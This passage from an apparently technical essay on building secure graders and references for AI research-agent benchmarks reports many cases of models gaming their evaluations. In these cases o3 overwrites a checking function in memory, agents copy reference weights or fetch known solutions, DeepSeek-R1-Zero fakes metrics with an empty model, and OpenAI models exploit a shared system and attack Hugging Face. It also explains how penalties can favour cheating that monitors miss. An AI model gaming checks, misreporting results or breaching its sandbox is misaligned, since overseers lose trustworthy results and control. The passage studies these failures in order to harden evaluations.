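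Recording the uncapped score is useful even when the reward is capped, because a result far above the reference is one of the easiest warning signs to check. A log that contains only the capped reward would not show it.

### Asking the agent not to cheat

The cheapest safeguard would be an instruction. METR tested this on a task in which the agent has to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. The final weights must stay within a set distance of those from the designer's reference run, so an agent can get an excellent time by skipping the training and copying the reference weights. METR added one of four instructions to the prompt, ran o3 20 times with each, and recorded how often its first response described a plan to cheat. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results:

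| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat |
| --- | --- |
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per prompt, the standard error of the 80% figure is about 9 points, so these differences could all be noise. The model seemed to understand the task. After it proposed the cheating plan in the GPU example, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

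A software engineer on a one-week course project later repeated part of this work on the fine-tuning task, using a version of RE-Bench adapted to different evaluation software. A model judging the transcripts found cheating in all 10 runs with the original prompt. Adding a sentence that forbade the agent to copy the reference model made no difference, and neither did a longer, clearer rewrite of the instructions. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the count to 3 of 10. When the engineer rewrote the prompt as a casual request from a colleague, o3 went back to cheating.

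If the warning had no effect, there would be about a 1 in 650 chance that all seven honest runs were in the group that received it. The engineer tried four new wordings, which makes a lucky result more likely, but chance is still an unconvincing explanation. The other limits matter more. The experiment covered one model and one task, with ten runs per prompt, and the engineer had tried the judge on only a few examples. The judge might also miss an agent that has stopped saying what it does. Even if the effect is real, a reward is unusable for training if three in ten attempts can earn it by cheating.

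### The grader

A safer approach is to grade the work on a machine that the agent has never controlled. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) did this in *OWE-Bench*, a set of 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. After the agent submits, only the files that the task specifies as the submission go to a separate verifier without internet access. The verifier has its own clean copy of the checking code, the hidden inputs and the true answers. Packages that the agent installed while working don't carry over. An agent can therefore edit every checking script in its workspace without affecting the grade. One model, Inkling, altered the script that collects its changes so that it would hide edits outside the permitted folders. Inkling then reversed the alteration, which would not have improved its grade.

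Making the grader's files read-only stops the agent from editing them, but not from changing the grader in memory. In the programming-contest example, o3's code replaced the checking function while the program was running, which left the file unchanged. The submitted code should run as a separate program, preferably on a separate machine, and return only its output.

The timer also has to be outside the submitted code, so each measurement includes the program's start-up time, which can hide real gains. Suppose an agent cuts a calculation from 2 milliseconds to 1, and starting the program takes one second. If the grader repeats the calculation 1,000 times, it measures 3 seconds for the old version and 2 for the new one, a speedup of 1.5 instead of 2. With 50,000 repeats, it measures 101 and 51 seconds, a speedup of 1.98.

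A grader's security shouldn't depend on the agent not knowing how it works. Before accepting a task, Cole and colleagues told agents to get the highest score they could without doing the engineering, and in some of these trials gave them the verifier's source code. A grader that withstands this will probably also withstand an agent that guesses how it works. The agent still needs to know what counts as a good result, so it can have a copy of the scoring code with development data, while the copy that produces the grade stays where the agent can't reach it.

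*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how much such protection helps. It gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as cleaning event logs, training a model or speeding up code. In the ordinary version, the grading script and some of its data were in the same workspace as the task files, which is common in public benchmarks. The hardened version restricted file access, protected the paths used in grading, checked each step explicitly and randomised intermediate results. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% and 82.8%). A stricter boundary around the grader had the largest effect of any single measure, cutting exploits by 41.5% on its own, while restricting file access cut them by 36.9%.

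Part of this drop is automatic, because Thaman counts reading the grader's private data as an exploit, even if the agent could have solved the task honestly, and the hardened version removes those data from the workspace. Removing them is still an improvement for a designer, but it doesn't mean that the agents stopped looking for them.

### The reference solution

In the fine-tuning task, the designer's reference weights were both the standard for checking the result and a ready-made answer. To prevent copying, the grader can run the submitted script on a clean machine without the reference weights, then compare the weights it produces with the reference. Similarly, if the grader computes the correct answer itself, it can wait until the submitted program has finished, so that the program can't find the answer.

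Withholding the reference solution from the environment helps only if the agent can't find it somewhere else. Rogero describes an audit in which the code editor company Cursor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. A model that reviewed the attempts classified 63% of the successful ones as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out. Blocking individual commands isn't enough, since agents in another of Rogero's cases responded by trying different commands to reach GitHub.

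Designers can cut off the agent's network access. Wang and colleagues let the solver's machine connect only to the service that runs the model. Cole and colleagues let agents search a copy of the web stored on 1 October 2026, before the tasks were published, and searches for the benchmark's solutions found none. They also ran five models with and without this search. The average reward differed by 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.018, so agents lose very little without web search on these tasks. The loss could be larger where the reference comes from a published paper that a search might find, but much of the gain from searching would then come from copying.

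None of this removes what a model learned in training, which may include the public winning solutions to old Kaggle competitions. All the papers that Wang and colleagues used are from 2026, so current models are less likely to have learned the papers' methods, but this protection will weaken as later models train on newer text.

### The test data

Agents tend to score higher on cases they can see, even without cheating. In *OWE-Bench*, final submissions scored an average of 18 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones, across the 21 tasks where Cole and colleagues could compare them. Grading on the provided cases would have rewarded this difference as if it were progress.

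In the environments of Wang and colleagues, the grader loads the test data into memory and deletes the copy on disk before it runs the submitted code. This defeats a program that searches the folders for an answer file. But if the submitted code runs inside the grading program, it might still find the data in memory, as o3's GPU program did, so it is best to also run the submitted code in a separate process.

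The protection was incomplete. A model that read the solver transcripts found access to held-out material, or to another run's graded record, in 22 of 480 chains (a chain is one model's three sessions in one environment). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some environments left grading materials within the agent's reach. The final test of each environment confirmed that it could start, accept a submission and grade it, but not that all secret material was inaccessible. One of the human experts found an environment whose files contained the definitions of the hidden test families, so a solution could have recognised each family instead of estimating the required quantity.

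Excluding the 22 chains changed no model's median score by more than 0.006 and left the ranking of the four models unchanged. This is good evidence that the comparison between models is sound, but weaker evidence that access made no difference in the affected environments, because the median of 120 scores hardly moves when five or six are removed. Among the 68 environments where a model beat the reference, four had a successful session with such access, so at least 64 of the results don't depend on it, as far as the transcripts show. In training, each of the 22 chains would have received its own reward, so a stable median would not prevent access from affecting the rewards.

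Hidden test cases can also leak through the program that generates them. In *OWE-Bench*, GPT-6.1 Sol tried and failed to reconstruct hidden answers by guessing private seeds one after another. Whether this works depends mainly on the number of possible seeds. Suppose the agent has the generator, can recognise the right seed, and needs a tenth of a second per guess. It can test all seeds from 0 to 9,999 in 17 minutes. Testing every 64-bit seed would take over 50 billion years, so the designer can easily prevent this attack by using a long random seed.

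### Test scores as a guide to the search

The agent can also use the test data without seeing them if it receives a test score for each version it tries. Teams on the public MLE-bench leaderboard usually run the benchmark on their own machines, where they also have the grader, so readers have to trust that the teams didn't use it to guide the search.

In 2026, a user posted a complaint about this in the benchmark's repository after reviewing the published code and reports of every entry they could find. The main allegation is against an agent with three entries, one of which led the main leaderboard with medals in 64.44% of the competitions. According to the complaint, the team's code graded every candidate solution on the private test data and added a bonus for each medal, and the agent used the result to decide which candidates to develop. The team had said that its agent used feedback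 only from a separate validation set. The user also says the team's repository was emptied in March 2026, after others had raised concerns, though earlier copies survive.

These claims are the user's reading of the code. The code was an example for one competition, the one about insults, so it doesn't prove that the leaderboard runs worked the same way.

The complaint also covers a second agent, which won medals in 50.67% of the competitions. It graded each submission on the test data and stopped once it had won a medal. This claim is better supported, because the complaint quotes the team's own paper, which describes the rule. The user considers this fundamentally different from steering by the exact score, but near a medal cut-off it can help almost as much. In the earlier example from the toxic comment competition, a method had a 16% chance of gold with any one seed. An agent that reran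 it with new seeds, learned its medal after each run and stopped at the first gold would win gold within ten runs about 82% of the time, without improving the method.

The maintainers had already moved two other entries to a separate list for using test feedback. The user objected that this punishes teams that disclose what they did, since only 15 of the 28 entries on the main list had published complete code and five had published neither code nor a report. The proposed fix was a single leaderboard with columns for test feedback, hardware and outside knowledge. This would remove a reason not to disclose, but readers would still depend on what each team reports.

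A designer who uses the score as a reward avoids this problem by running the grader and returning nothing until the agent has finished. The remaining risk is that a developer tunes the agent's prompts or tools after seeing its test scores. Each round of tuning adapts the agent a little more to the test data, so developers should tune on different tasks.

### The submitted work

If a grader checks only the results an agent reports, the agent can pass without doing the work. In one of Thaman's tasks, an agent had to train a model and report its accuracy measures. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, inferred that the script never loaded the model, and submitted plausible numbers with an empty model file. The submission passed the visible checks but failed when Thaman's grader recomputed the results on hidden data.

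The safest form of this check is to rerun everything from the submitted source code, as in AI4AI-Bench. This takes as much compute as the training run, but it shows whether the submitted code produces the claimed result. A rerun doesn't catch a program that works only on familiar cases, so the program also has to be tested on new ones. In seven trials of *OWE-Bench*, Gemini 4 Argon added fast paths to an interpreter for functions in the public test programs, and all seven failed the hidden checks.

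The reference itself can limit the reward from some shortcuts. In another *OWE-Bench* task, the agent had to write a program that turns drawings into three-dimensional models of machine parts. In ten trials, the program returned a stored copy of a public example. Cole and colleagues had set the task's baseline at the score of such a copy, so the trick earned little. Six of the ten trials got some raw score. After normalisation, three of these scored zero and the other three scored between 3 and 21 points, which the auditors then set to zero.

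Setting the zero point at the score of the best known shortcut takes little effort and could work for many tasks. The designer tries the obvious tricks, such as predicting the most common class, returning a stored example or running a supplied search tool, and uses the highest score as the zero point. Tricks that score slightly worse then get no reward either. An honest agent also gets no reward until it beats the shortcut, which seems acceptable unless the shortcut is so good that few agents can beat it.

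### How much cheating remains

The audit of *OWE-Bench* is the most encouraging recent result. Model reviewers read all 2,912 trials, which came from 14 models, and Cole and colleagues checked each finding by hand. They found an attempt to exploit the task or the grader in 38 trials (1.3%). No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. Eight trials gained points through other exploits, six by using the stored parts and two by keeping working memory outside the permitted workspace. Setting these scores to zero lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points and did not change the ranking. The reviewers counted a trial only if its commands showed an intent to exploit, so the true number may be higher.

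In training, even a rate of 1.3% matters. The next table shows how often a group of eight attempts at the same task would contain at least one case, if attempts were independent and the model in training behaved like the ones in each study:

| Study | What it counted | Rate | Groups with at least one case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR, o3 on HCAST | Runs with reward hacking | 0.7% | 5% |
| Thaman, hardened version | Runs with an exploit | 0.8% | 6% |
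| Cole and colleagues | Trials with an attempted exploit | 1.3% | 10% |
| Wang and colleagues | Chains with access to held-out or graded material | 4.6% | 31% |
| Thaman, ordinary version | Runs with an exploit | 6.5% | 42% |
| METR, o3 on RE-Bench | Runs with reward hacking | About 30% | 94% |

These rates don't rank the environments, because they come from different models and count different things, and many of the attempts failed. A failed attempt usually earns a low reward, so training discourages it, and the risk comes from the attempts that succeed.

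Agents cheat more on harder tasks. Thaman also ran versions of the tasks that needed more honest work (a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12) but offered the same opportunities to cheat. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An increase as small as Claude Sonnet 4.5's could be chance on its own, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise in all 13 models. This is another reason not to set a threshold far beyond what the agent can reach. If an agent passes honestly once in 1,000 attempts and cheats successfully once in 100, about ten of every eleven rewards go to cheating.

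Isolation can also fail through shared services outside the environment. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months, first to exchange messages and later with administrator rights. OpenAI noticed in early July 2026, after the system crashed. It withdrew the access, fixed the faults and continued training. Days later, the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, apparently to cheat on their tests. A sandbox is only as secure as the shared services it depends on, so the designer should list every connection it needs, including the one for installing packages.

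A designer can give zero reward to cheating attempts caught during training, as the judge in Wang and colleagues' environments does. METR warns that penalties of this kind can teach the model to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of crude cheating and 20% of subtle cheating, and an undetected cheat earns a reward of 1. Crude cheating then earns 0.05 on average and subtle cheating earns 0.80, so the penalty favors subtle cheating. METR suggests using the monitor to find the fault in the scoring function and repairing it, instead of punishing the model. The repair removes the reward for every attempt that relies on the same fault, including those the monitor missed.

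## Checking that a win is not tied to one implementation

Even when the reference is sound and the grader is secure, an agent can beat the reference with a change that helps only with the one codebase, dataset, model size and compute budget the designer used to measure it. The reward depends only on results in that setting, so the agent has no incentive to test whether the change works elsewhere.

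In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight H100 GPUs. The contest has produced both narrow and general wins. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by refining the program's GPU kernels (the small routines that run on the GPU) and removing repeated calculations. The gain is real, but anyone training a different model would probably have to redo most of this work. The contest also led to Muon, an optimiser (the rule that updates a model's weights during training), which developers later used to train Kimi K2, a far larger model.

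Aster's win differs from tampering and from luck. When o3 replaced the grader's checking function on RE-Bench, there was no improvement at all. When an agent submits its luckiest seed, a rerun with new seeds will usually wipe out the gain. Aster's program should still be faster when someone reruns it on the same hardware. To find out how far such a gain extends, the designer has to change the setting:

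| Source of the win | Clean grader | New seeds | Another setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tampering with the grader | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
| A lucky seed | Remains | Disappears | Disappears |
| A fit to one implementation | Remains | Remains | Shrinks or disappears |
| A general improvement | Remains | Remains | Remains |

### Test data from different conditions

The easiest check is to build the held-out test set under different conditions from the development set. If the designer splits one pool of data at random, the test items share every accidental feature of the development items, and a method that relies on those features will pass. Wang and colleagues therefore require the two sets to differ along a documented condition, which the author agent names and the reviewer agent checks. In the task where a robot chooses its footholds, for example, the test terrain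 comes from generators that the designers held back.

Expert reviewers gave these environments an average of 4.33 out of 5 on this criterion, where a 1 means a random split presented as a real difference. The AI judges gave the same environments 4.67 but gave the 34 hand-built RSI-Exam tasks only 3.23, so human designers seem to neglect this step fairly often.

Agents usually don't make up for a weak split themselves. Wang and colleagues had a model label the behaviour in every solver session, though no person checked the labels. According to these labels, agents tested on data they had not used for fitting in 41% of Claude Opus 5's sessions, 31% of GPT-5.6-sol's, 6% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's and 5% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Instead, agents commonly kept a change because the development score rose, or fitted constants to the development set. The rules allow both.

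Grading under a changed condition takes no extra work, but the designer needs data from a second condition. A simulator can generate that data easily. With collected data, the designer has to find a natural grouping, such as hospital, year or speaker, and keep whole groups out of the training set.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, measured what agents do when the public test set lacks this protection. They built three kinds of synthetic task, each with a planted shortcut that raises the public score and fails on a hidden split:

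| Task | Shortcut | Runs judged to be reward hacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict a number for rows that share a source, such as a user | Average the training values of the same user | 82.5% |
| Predict a number for rows that have near-copies in the training data | Copy the value of the near-copy | 72.5% |
| Predict a coin flip from random features | Fit the public labels | 16.3% |

In the first task, each value is the sum of a part that depends on the features, an offset that belongs to the user, and noise. Suppose the offsets have a standard deviation of 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A model that learns only from the features has a typical error of at least √(4 + 1) ≈ 2.24. An agent can get close to 1 by averaging each user's training values to estimate that user's offset. This doesn't work on the hidden split, which contains only new users with no training values to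 average.

Seven agents each attempted 180 tasks, and two AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. On the tasks that measure error, the median gap between the public and hidden scores was 1.005 for these runs and 0.012 for the others. On the coin-flip task, the median gap was 25 percentage points for these runs and half a point for the others. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so the gaps show that the labels are consistent but don't independently validate them. Warning agents against shortcuts in the prompt lowered the rate of reward hacking only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

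The 57.1% is not an estimate for ordinary tasks, because Prasad and colleagues planted a shortcut in every task they tested. It is also debatable whether looking up a user's average is cheating. In half the runs the instructions asked only for the best public score, and a shop that wants to predict the spending of its existing customers should use their history. The designer has to decide which condition will change when people use the method, and change that condition in the test set. In MLE-bench's rebuilt speech-recognition competition, the training and test sets may share speakers, which would be the same weakness if the aim is to recognise new voices.

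### Validation scores in Kaggle competitions

Agents on MLE-bench usually decide which of their solutions to submit by testing them on part of the training data. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* that choosing by test score instead would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points. One explanation is that, after many rounds of search, the agents' solutions overfit the validation items. Another is that the agents evaluate their solutions poorly and choose some that scored well through luck or error.

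In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations on 30 competitions with three runs each. When agents computed their own validation scores, their solutions beat an average of 56.8% of human entries after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72 hours. When a separate program scored every solution on a fixed set of labels that the agents couldn't see, the average rose from 71.8% to 76.0% over the same period.

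Hambardzumyan and colleagues also kept another set of labels out of the search. Choosing the final solution on this set worked about as well as choosing it on the set that had guided the search. It should have worked clearly better if the agents had overfitted to the search set. The researchers conclude that inconsistent measurement caused most of the earlier decline. Agents had changed their validation splits between solutions, and in some cases a bug produced a perfect score. They add that true overfitting may still appear when agents get more compute.

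Later results fit this explanation. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave agents 24 hours per competition. When an agent made many independent attempts and submitted the one with the best validation score, it finished 6.8 percentile points below what choosing by test score would have given. The gap was smaller for one long session, at 1.9 points, presumably because the agent kept reusing the same validation code. On a smaller set of competitions, the gap was 9.7 points for three agents working in parallel and messaging each other, compared with 2.8 for a single agent. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) reports that local validation scores agreed with test performance only 72.2% of the time, and attributes this to overfitting and differences between the validation and test data.

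Much of the gap therefore comes from poor measurement, which a fixed hidden evaluation can reduce. When a method scores high on validation but lower on the test set, the designer has to rule out noise before concluding that the agent fitted the method to the validation items.

People have the same problem, which is why Kaggle hides the private leaderboard until a competition ends. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that the public and private scores in a brain tumour competition were on entirely different scales. Entrants could infer little about a model's score on one set of patients from its score on the other.

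### A second implementation

The next check is to have someone rebuild the method without the agent's code. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) automates this with three Claude Opus agents. The first improves a training script for up to several hundred rounds and receives a validation score after each. The second condenses the winning strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. The third rebuilds the method from this prompt, the training data and the original starter code, without access to the first agent's code or the validation data.

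Across eight datasets, including census records, images and text, the first agent set a new best score 41 times. Versions rebuilt from 32-token prompts beat or came within 5% of 38 of these scores. The three failures were on two image datasets, where the short prompt left out necessary detail. With an empty prompt, the third agent reached only the level of the first round, so the improvement depended on the prompt.

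Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the check fail. They told the first agent to maximise validation accuracy by any means and gave it the validation examples, which it often added to its training data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. Versions rebuilt from 128-token prompts scored clearly below the validation score at all 38, and at 6 of the other 64.

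These error rates are good, but a designer shouldn't automatically withhold the reward when a rebuild fails. Suppose 10 of every 100 wins are overfitted. The check would flag all 10, plus about 8 of the 90 sound ones, so nearly half the flags would be false alarms. In addition, the experiment used blatant overfitting, and subtler cases may be harder to catch.

The check works because a short prompt can't hold much information about thousands of validation items. Bertran and colleagues express this as a bound. If the prompt has at most *B* tokens from a vocabulary of size *V*, and there are *n* validation items, then with probability 1 − δ the rebuilt model's validation error differs from its true error by at most

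√(((*B* + 1) ln *V* + ln(2/δ)) / 2*n*)

With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, 5,000 items and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.20, or 20 percentage points, which is too wide to judge a small gain. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the formula.

The same reasoning gives a tighter result if the grader returns one bit instead of a score, indicating whether the new version beat the best one so far. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, there are only about 14 million ways to reach the seventh improvement, and the error bound with 5,000 items falls to 4.7 points. On all eight datasets, agents that received only this bit did at least as well on held-out data as agents that saw full scores, so in these tests a designer could have used this rule for the development data without lowering held-out performance.

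A rebuild takes one agent session and one training run per win. It catches gains that depend on details of the agent's code or on the validation items. It won't catch a gain that depends on the dataset or the starter code if the second agent uses the same ones, as it did here. For a stricter test, the designer can give the second agent a different codebase. Aster's kernel refinements would probably fail that test, which would correctly show that the gain is specific to one program.

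### Another model size or budget

Training-speed contests use small models because a run takes minutes, but a trick that works on a small model may not work on a larger one. *Ky Fan Norms and Beyond* (2025) moved Muon and two variants, F-Muon and S-Muon, from the small NanoGPT model to GPT-2 Medium (about 345 million parameters). The speedrun at this size requires a loss of at most 2.92. After 5,960 training steps, Muon reached 2.9198, F-Muon 2.9215 and S-Muon 2.9235. Under a threshold reward, Muon would earn 1 and the variants 0, though the differences are so small that another seed might change the order. Muon also had a slightly lower loss than the variants after further training on a collection of short stories.

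Muon is good evidence that a gain from a speed contest can transfer. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because people notice the one method that spreads and forget the other records. The three AI systems compared in *Aster* sped up the record program by 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%. Without tests on other models, nobody can tell how much of these speedups would be useful elsewhere.

Gains can also depend on which model runs the agent. Brilliantov and colleagues compared a single session of a coding agent with four more elaborate systems that direct a language model through many steps. With the strongest models, none of the four did better than the single session. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, MLEvolve had a higher average than the single session, though the uncertainty ranges for medals overlapped. A designer who tested only Gemma might have concluded that more elaborate systems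 help in general.

The compute budget matters in the same way. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared agents that could run and debug code interactively with a version that wrote each solution in a single step. The interactive agents led by 5.5 percentile points after 3 hours, 3.2 after 24 hours and 2.3 after 72 hours. Each average has a standard error of more than 3 points, so the decline is only suggestive, but it would be expected if interaction mainly saves time. On these averages, an environment with a three-hour limit would reward interaction more than twice as much as one with a three-day limit.

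Testing a second model size or budget can take far more compute than the original run. If the larger model needs ten times as much, one check uses as much compute as ten gradings at the original size. The designer also has to tune and measure the reference again at the new size.

### A second dataset, and solutions the agent already knows

A method may work in every codebase and still suit only one dataset. Running it on a second dataset catches this but requires another reference. A new dataset also helps because the agent may recall a published solution to a public task. Such a solution can earn a valid score, but that score is little evidence of how the agent would handle an unsolved problem.

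Chan and colleagues looked for this effect in 2024 with GPT-4o. They measured its base model's familiarity with each competition as the average probability it gave to the words of the main page and the five most popular discussion posts, which usually describe winning solutions. A model tends to give higher probabilities to text it has trained on. They found no correlation between familiarity and the agent's score. This test could miss an effect if the most discussed competitions also had the strongest entrants, since familiarity would then help on tasks that were harder to win.

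They then rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove the competition's name and every mention of Kaggle. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of competitions with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones, with standard errors of 0.6 and 1.0 points. A program that compares code also found no medal-winning submission that had copied one of the popular public notebooks.

This is reasonable evidence that memorised solutions didn't inflate GPT-4o's results much. For later models it settles very little:

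- The standard errors leave room for a true drop of about 2.4 points, more than a quarter of the medals.
- GPT-4o won so few medals that it may often have lacked the skill to turn a remembered strategy into working code. The strongest version of AIRA2 won medals in 76.7% of its runs, and could make much better use of such knowledge.
- Later models may have trained on more discussions of these competitions, including solutions that other agents produced for MLE-bench itself.
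- The disguise covered the descriptions, so the data may still have given a competition away. GPT-4's base model could reproduce several rows from the dataset of a well-known Kaggle competition about the Titanic.

Chan and colleagues make no guarantee about future models and suggest adding new competitions regularly. Repeating the disguise test with each new model would take fairly little work compared with building a new benchmark, but the test would still miss a model that recognises the data.

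As another check, *KompeteAI* (2025) submitted the agents' solutions for the MLE-Bench-Lite competitions to Kaggle. All the comparable systems won fewer medals there than on MLE-bench. Recall can't easily explain the difference, since the competitions were the same. The rebuilt test sets are a more likely cause, because they may be easier for an agent than the originals. *KompeteAI* also introduced a benchmark that includes recent competitions, which protects better against recall.

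### Removing the changes one at a time

A winning submission usually contains several changes, and the checks above test them together. To find out which change produced the gain, the designer can remove one at a time and retrain (ablation). Suppose the reference scores 0.800, and an agent reaches 0.830 with a new loss function, a newer pretrained model and a longer training schedule. The score is 0.829 without the new loss function, 0.806 without the newer model and 0.824 without the longer schedule. The newer model accounts for most of the gain, and the loss function contributes almost nothing, though the agent might have described it as its main idea.

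A speedrun record can combine several changes, so the total speedup doesn't show which of them to use elsewhere. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) asks agents to reproduce improvements to NanoGPT and gives them hints. The hint for one record lists a new way of encoding word positions, simpler normalisation, a higher learning rate with a different schedule, and normalised gradients, which together doubled the training speed. The hint gives the learning rate as 0.0015 before and 0.0018 after, but the changelog it cites lists a threefold increase.

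Agents seldom use ablation to isolate contributions unprompted. According to Wang and colleagues' labels, they did so in 9% of sessions with Claude Opus 5, 3% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fewer than 1% with GPT-5.6-sol and none with Claude Haiku 4.5.

Ablation takes many runs because the differences between versions are small. With the noise in the earlier example, detecting an effect of 0.004 took 16 runs of each version. Testing three changes requires four versions, the full submission and one without each change, for a total of 64 runs. Ablation can also make useful changes look useless when they do the same job. If either of two methods is enough to prevent overfitting, removing only one leaves the score unchanged. Adding each change separately to the reference reveals the overlap but requires three more versions.

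A short prompt can serve as a first check that uses fewer resources. Bertran and colleagues compressed a language-model strategy with about 30 non-default choices into shorter and shorter prompts. Performance held with prompts as short as 16 tokens but dropped sharply at 8, when the prompt no longer specified the batch size and two details of the architecture. This suggests that most of the 30 choices were either unimportant or ones a competent agent would make anyway.

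### Putting the checks into a training reward

The measurements above all come from evaluations or finished methods, so they don't show whether training on such checks would make agents look for general improvements. Some of the checks fit into a reward much more easily than others. The designer can test every attempt on data from different conditions. Rebuilding a method or running 64 ablations for each of thousands of attempts would take far too much compute, so the designer can apply those two checks to a random sample of wins and use the failures to repair the environment.

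The grader can run each submission in a second setting and combine the two gains. Suppose one method gains 0.030 in the first setting and loses 0.010 in the second, while another gains 0.008 in both. Averaging the gains ranks the first method higher, 0.010 against 0.008. Rewarding only the smaller gain ranks the second method higher, 0.008 against −0.010. Using the smaller gain is better if the aim is a change that works everywhere. However, the smaller of two noisy gains is lower on average than either, so the designer would need to measure both several times.

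If the second setting never changes, an agent in training can adapt to it too. The designer can instead prepare, say, ten datasets or model sizes, each with its own frozen reference, show the agent three, and have the grader draw from the other seven after the agent submits.

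## Replacing a reference that has gone out of date

A frozen reference stays the same while methods and models improve. Eventually agents beat it so easily that a win carries little information, and the designer has to change the reference, the task or the whole scale.

Better methods are the most obvious reason a reference goes out of date. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that newer tools may make old competitions easier. They rated each competition's complexity for a present-day engineer and may revise the ratings as capabilities advance.

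A model may also have learned the solution in training, and freezing the reference can't fix that. METR (2026) notes that the statements and solutions of all five RE-Bench tasks in its current test suite are public, although the listings ask developers not to train on them.

Finally, a reference can go out of date even if nobody has published anything new about the task, because agents get better at using existing methods.

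How to fix an outdated reference depends on why it went out of date. If methods have improved, the designer can tune the reference again with the new methods. If the solution is public, the designer needs a new task, because a stronger reference only sets a higher bar for recall. If agents have improved, either a retuned reference or a new task may work, depending on how much room for improvement the task has left.

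### How quickly agents have passed the references

The figures below come from evaluations, so they show how quickly references become outdated for new models, but not for models that train on them.

The 16.9% medal rate of o1-preview, the best that Chan and colleagues measured, dates from October 2024. The model worked through AIDE, a program that searches through many candidate solutions. The leaderboard on their repository page, as of April 2026, lists the same system at 17.1%. The table shows the best result at several dates, without the entries that the page marks for using leaked test labels:

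| Date of entry | Agent and model | Time limit | Competitions with a medal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | AIDE, o1-preview | 24 hours | 17.1% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo, o3 | 24 hours | 31.6% |
| October 2025 | Famou-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 hours | 43.6% |
| December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 hours | 59.6% |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 12 hours | 61.3% |

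MLEvolve tied with an entry from January that had used the full 24 hours. It won medals in 80% of the low-complexity competitions, 58% of the medium ones and 42% of the high ones.

The highest figure on the list is 77.8%, from Disarray, an agent that combines four models. The page marks it for known leakage, and its code isn't public. The page's known issues include four competitions whose files give away the test answers or make a near-perfect score trivial. Those four are worth 5.3 percentage points, about a third of Disarray's lead over MLEvolve, so leakage can explain the whole lead only if the agent also used leaks that nobody has listed. The April list doesn't include the 64.4% entry that drew the complaint about test feedback.

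A medal reward can give an agent no training signal even at a medal rate of 61%, because the reward is computed on one competition at a time. An agent that always wins a medal in 46 of the 75 competitions and never in the other 29 has that rate, but its reward never varies within any competition. The real pattern may be fairly close to this. Famou-Agent 2.0 won medals in 40% of the high-complexity competitions with a standard error of zero, which means it won medals in exactly six of the 15 in every run. The leaderboard doesn't list which six, but the simplest explanation is that they were the same ones each time.

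RE-Bench's pass mark went out of date faster. METR uses RE-Bench to estimate time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time), which requires turning each continuous score into a pass or a failure. The pass mark for each task is the average score of human runs that lasted seven to nine hours (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). Perhaps half of those runs would pass.

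Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a table computed from METR's published logs, puts the pass rate at 0.03 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.19 for o3, 0.38 for GPT-5, 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.97 for Claude Opus 4.6. The last two figures are probably not like for like. Stanford's table covers seven tasks, while METR's current suite has five. METR lists the four of these that Opus 4.5 didn't always pass:

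| RE-Bench task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NanoGPT chat RL | 0% | 100% |
| Rust CodeContests inference | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| Fix embedding | 50% | 100% |

If Opus 4.5 passed the fifth task every time, its average over the five is 40%. The jump from one model to the next was therefore even larger than Stanford's figures suggest.

METR says that Opus 4.6's high scores on RE-Bench seem legitimate, despite the suspicion of cheating that o3's record there might raise. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR notes that RE-Bench tasks are about optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is particularly good at. When METR leaves out all public tasks, the model's time horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons change by only 5 to 10%. METR suspects that this mostly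 reflects how much a handful of tasks can move the estimate.

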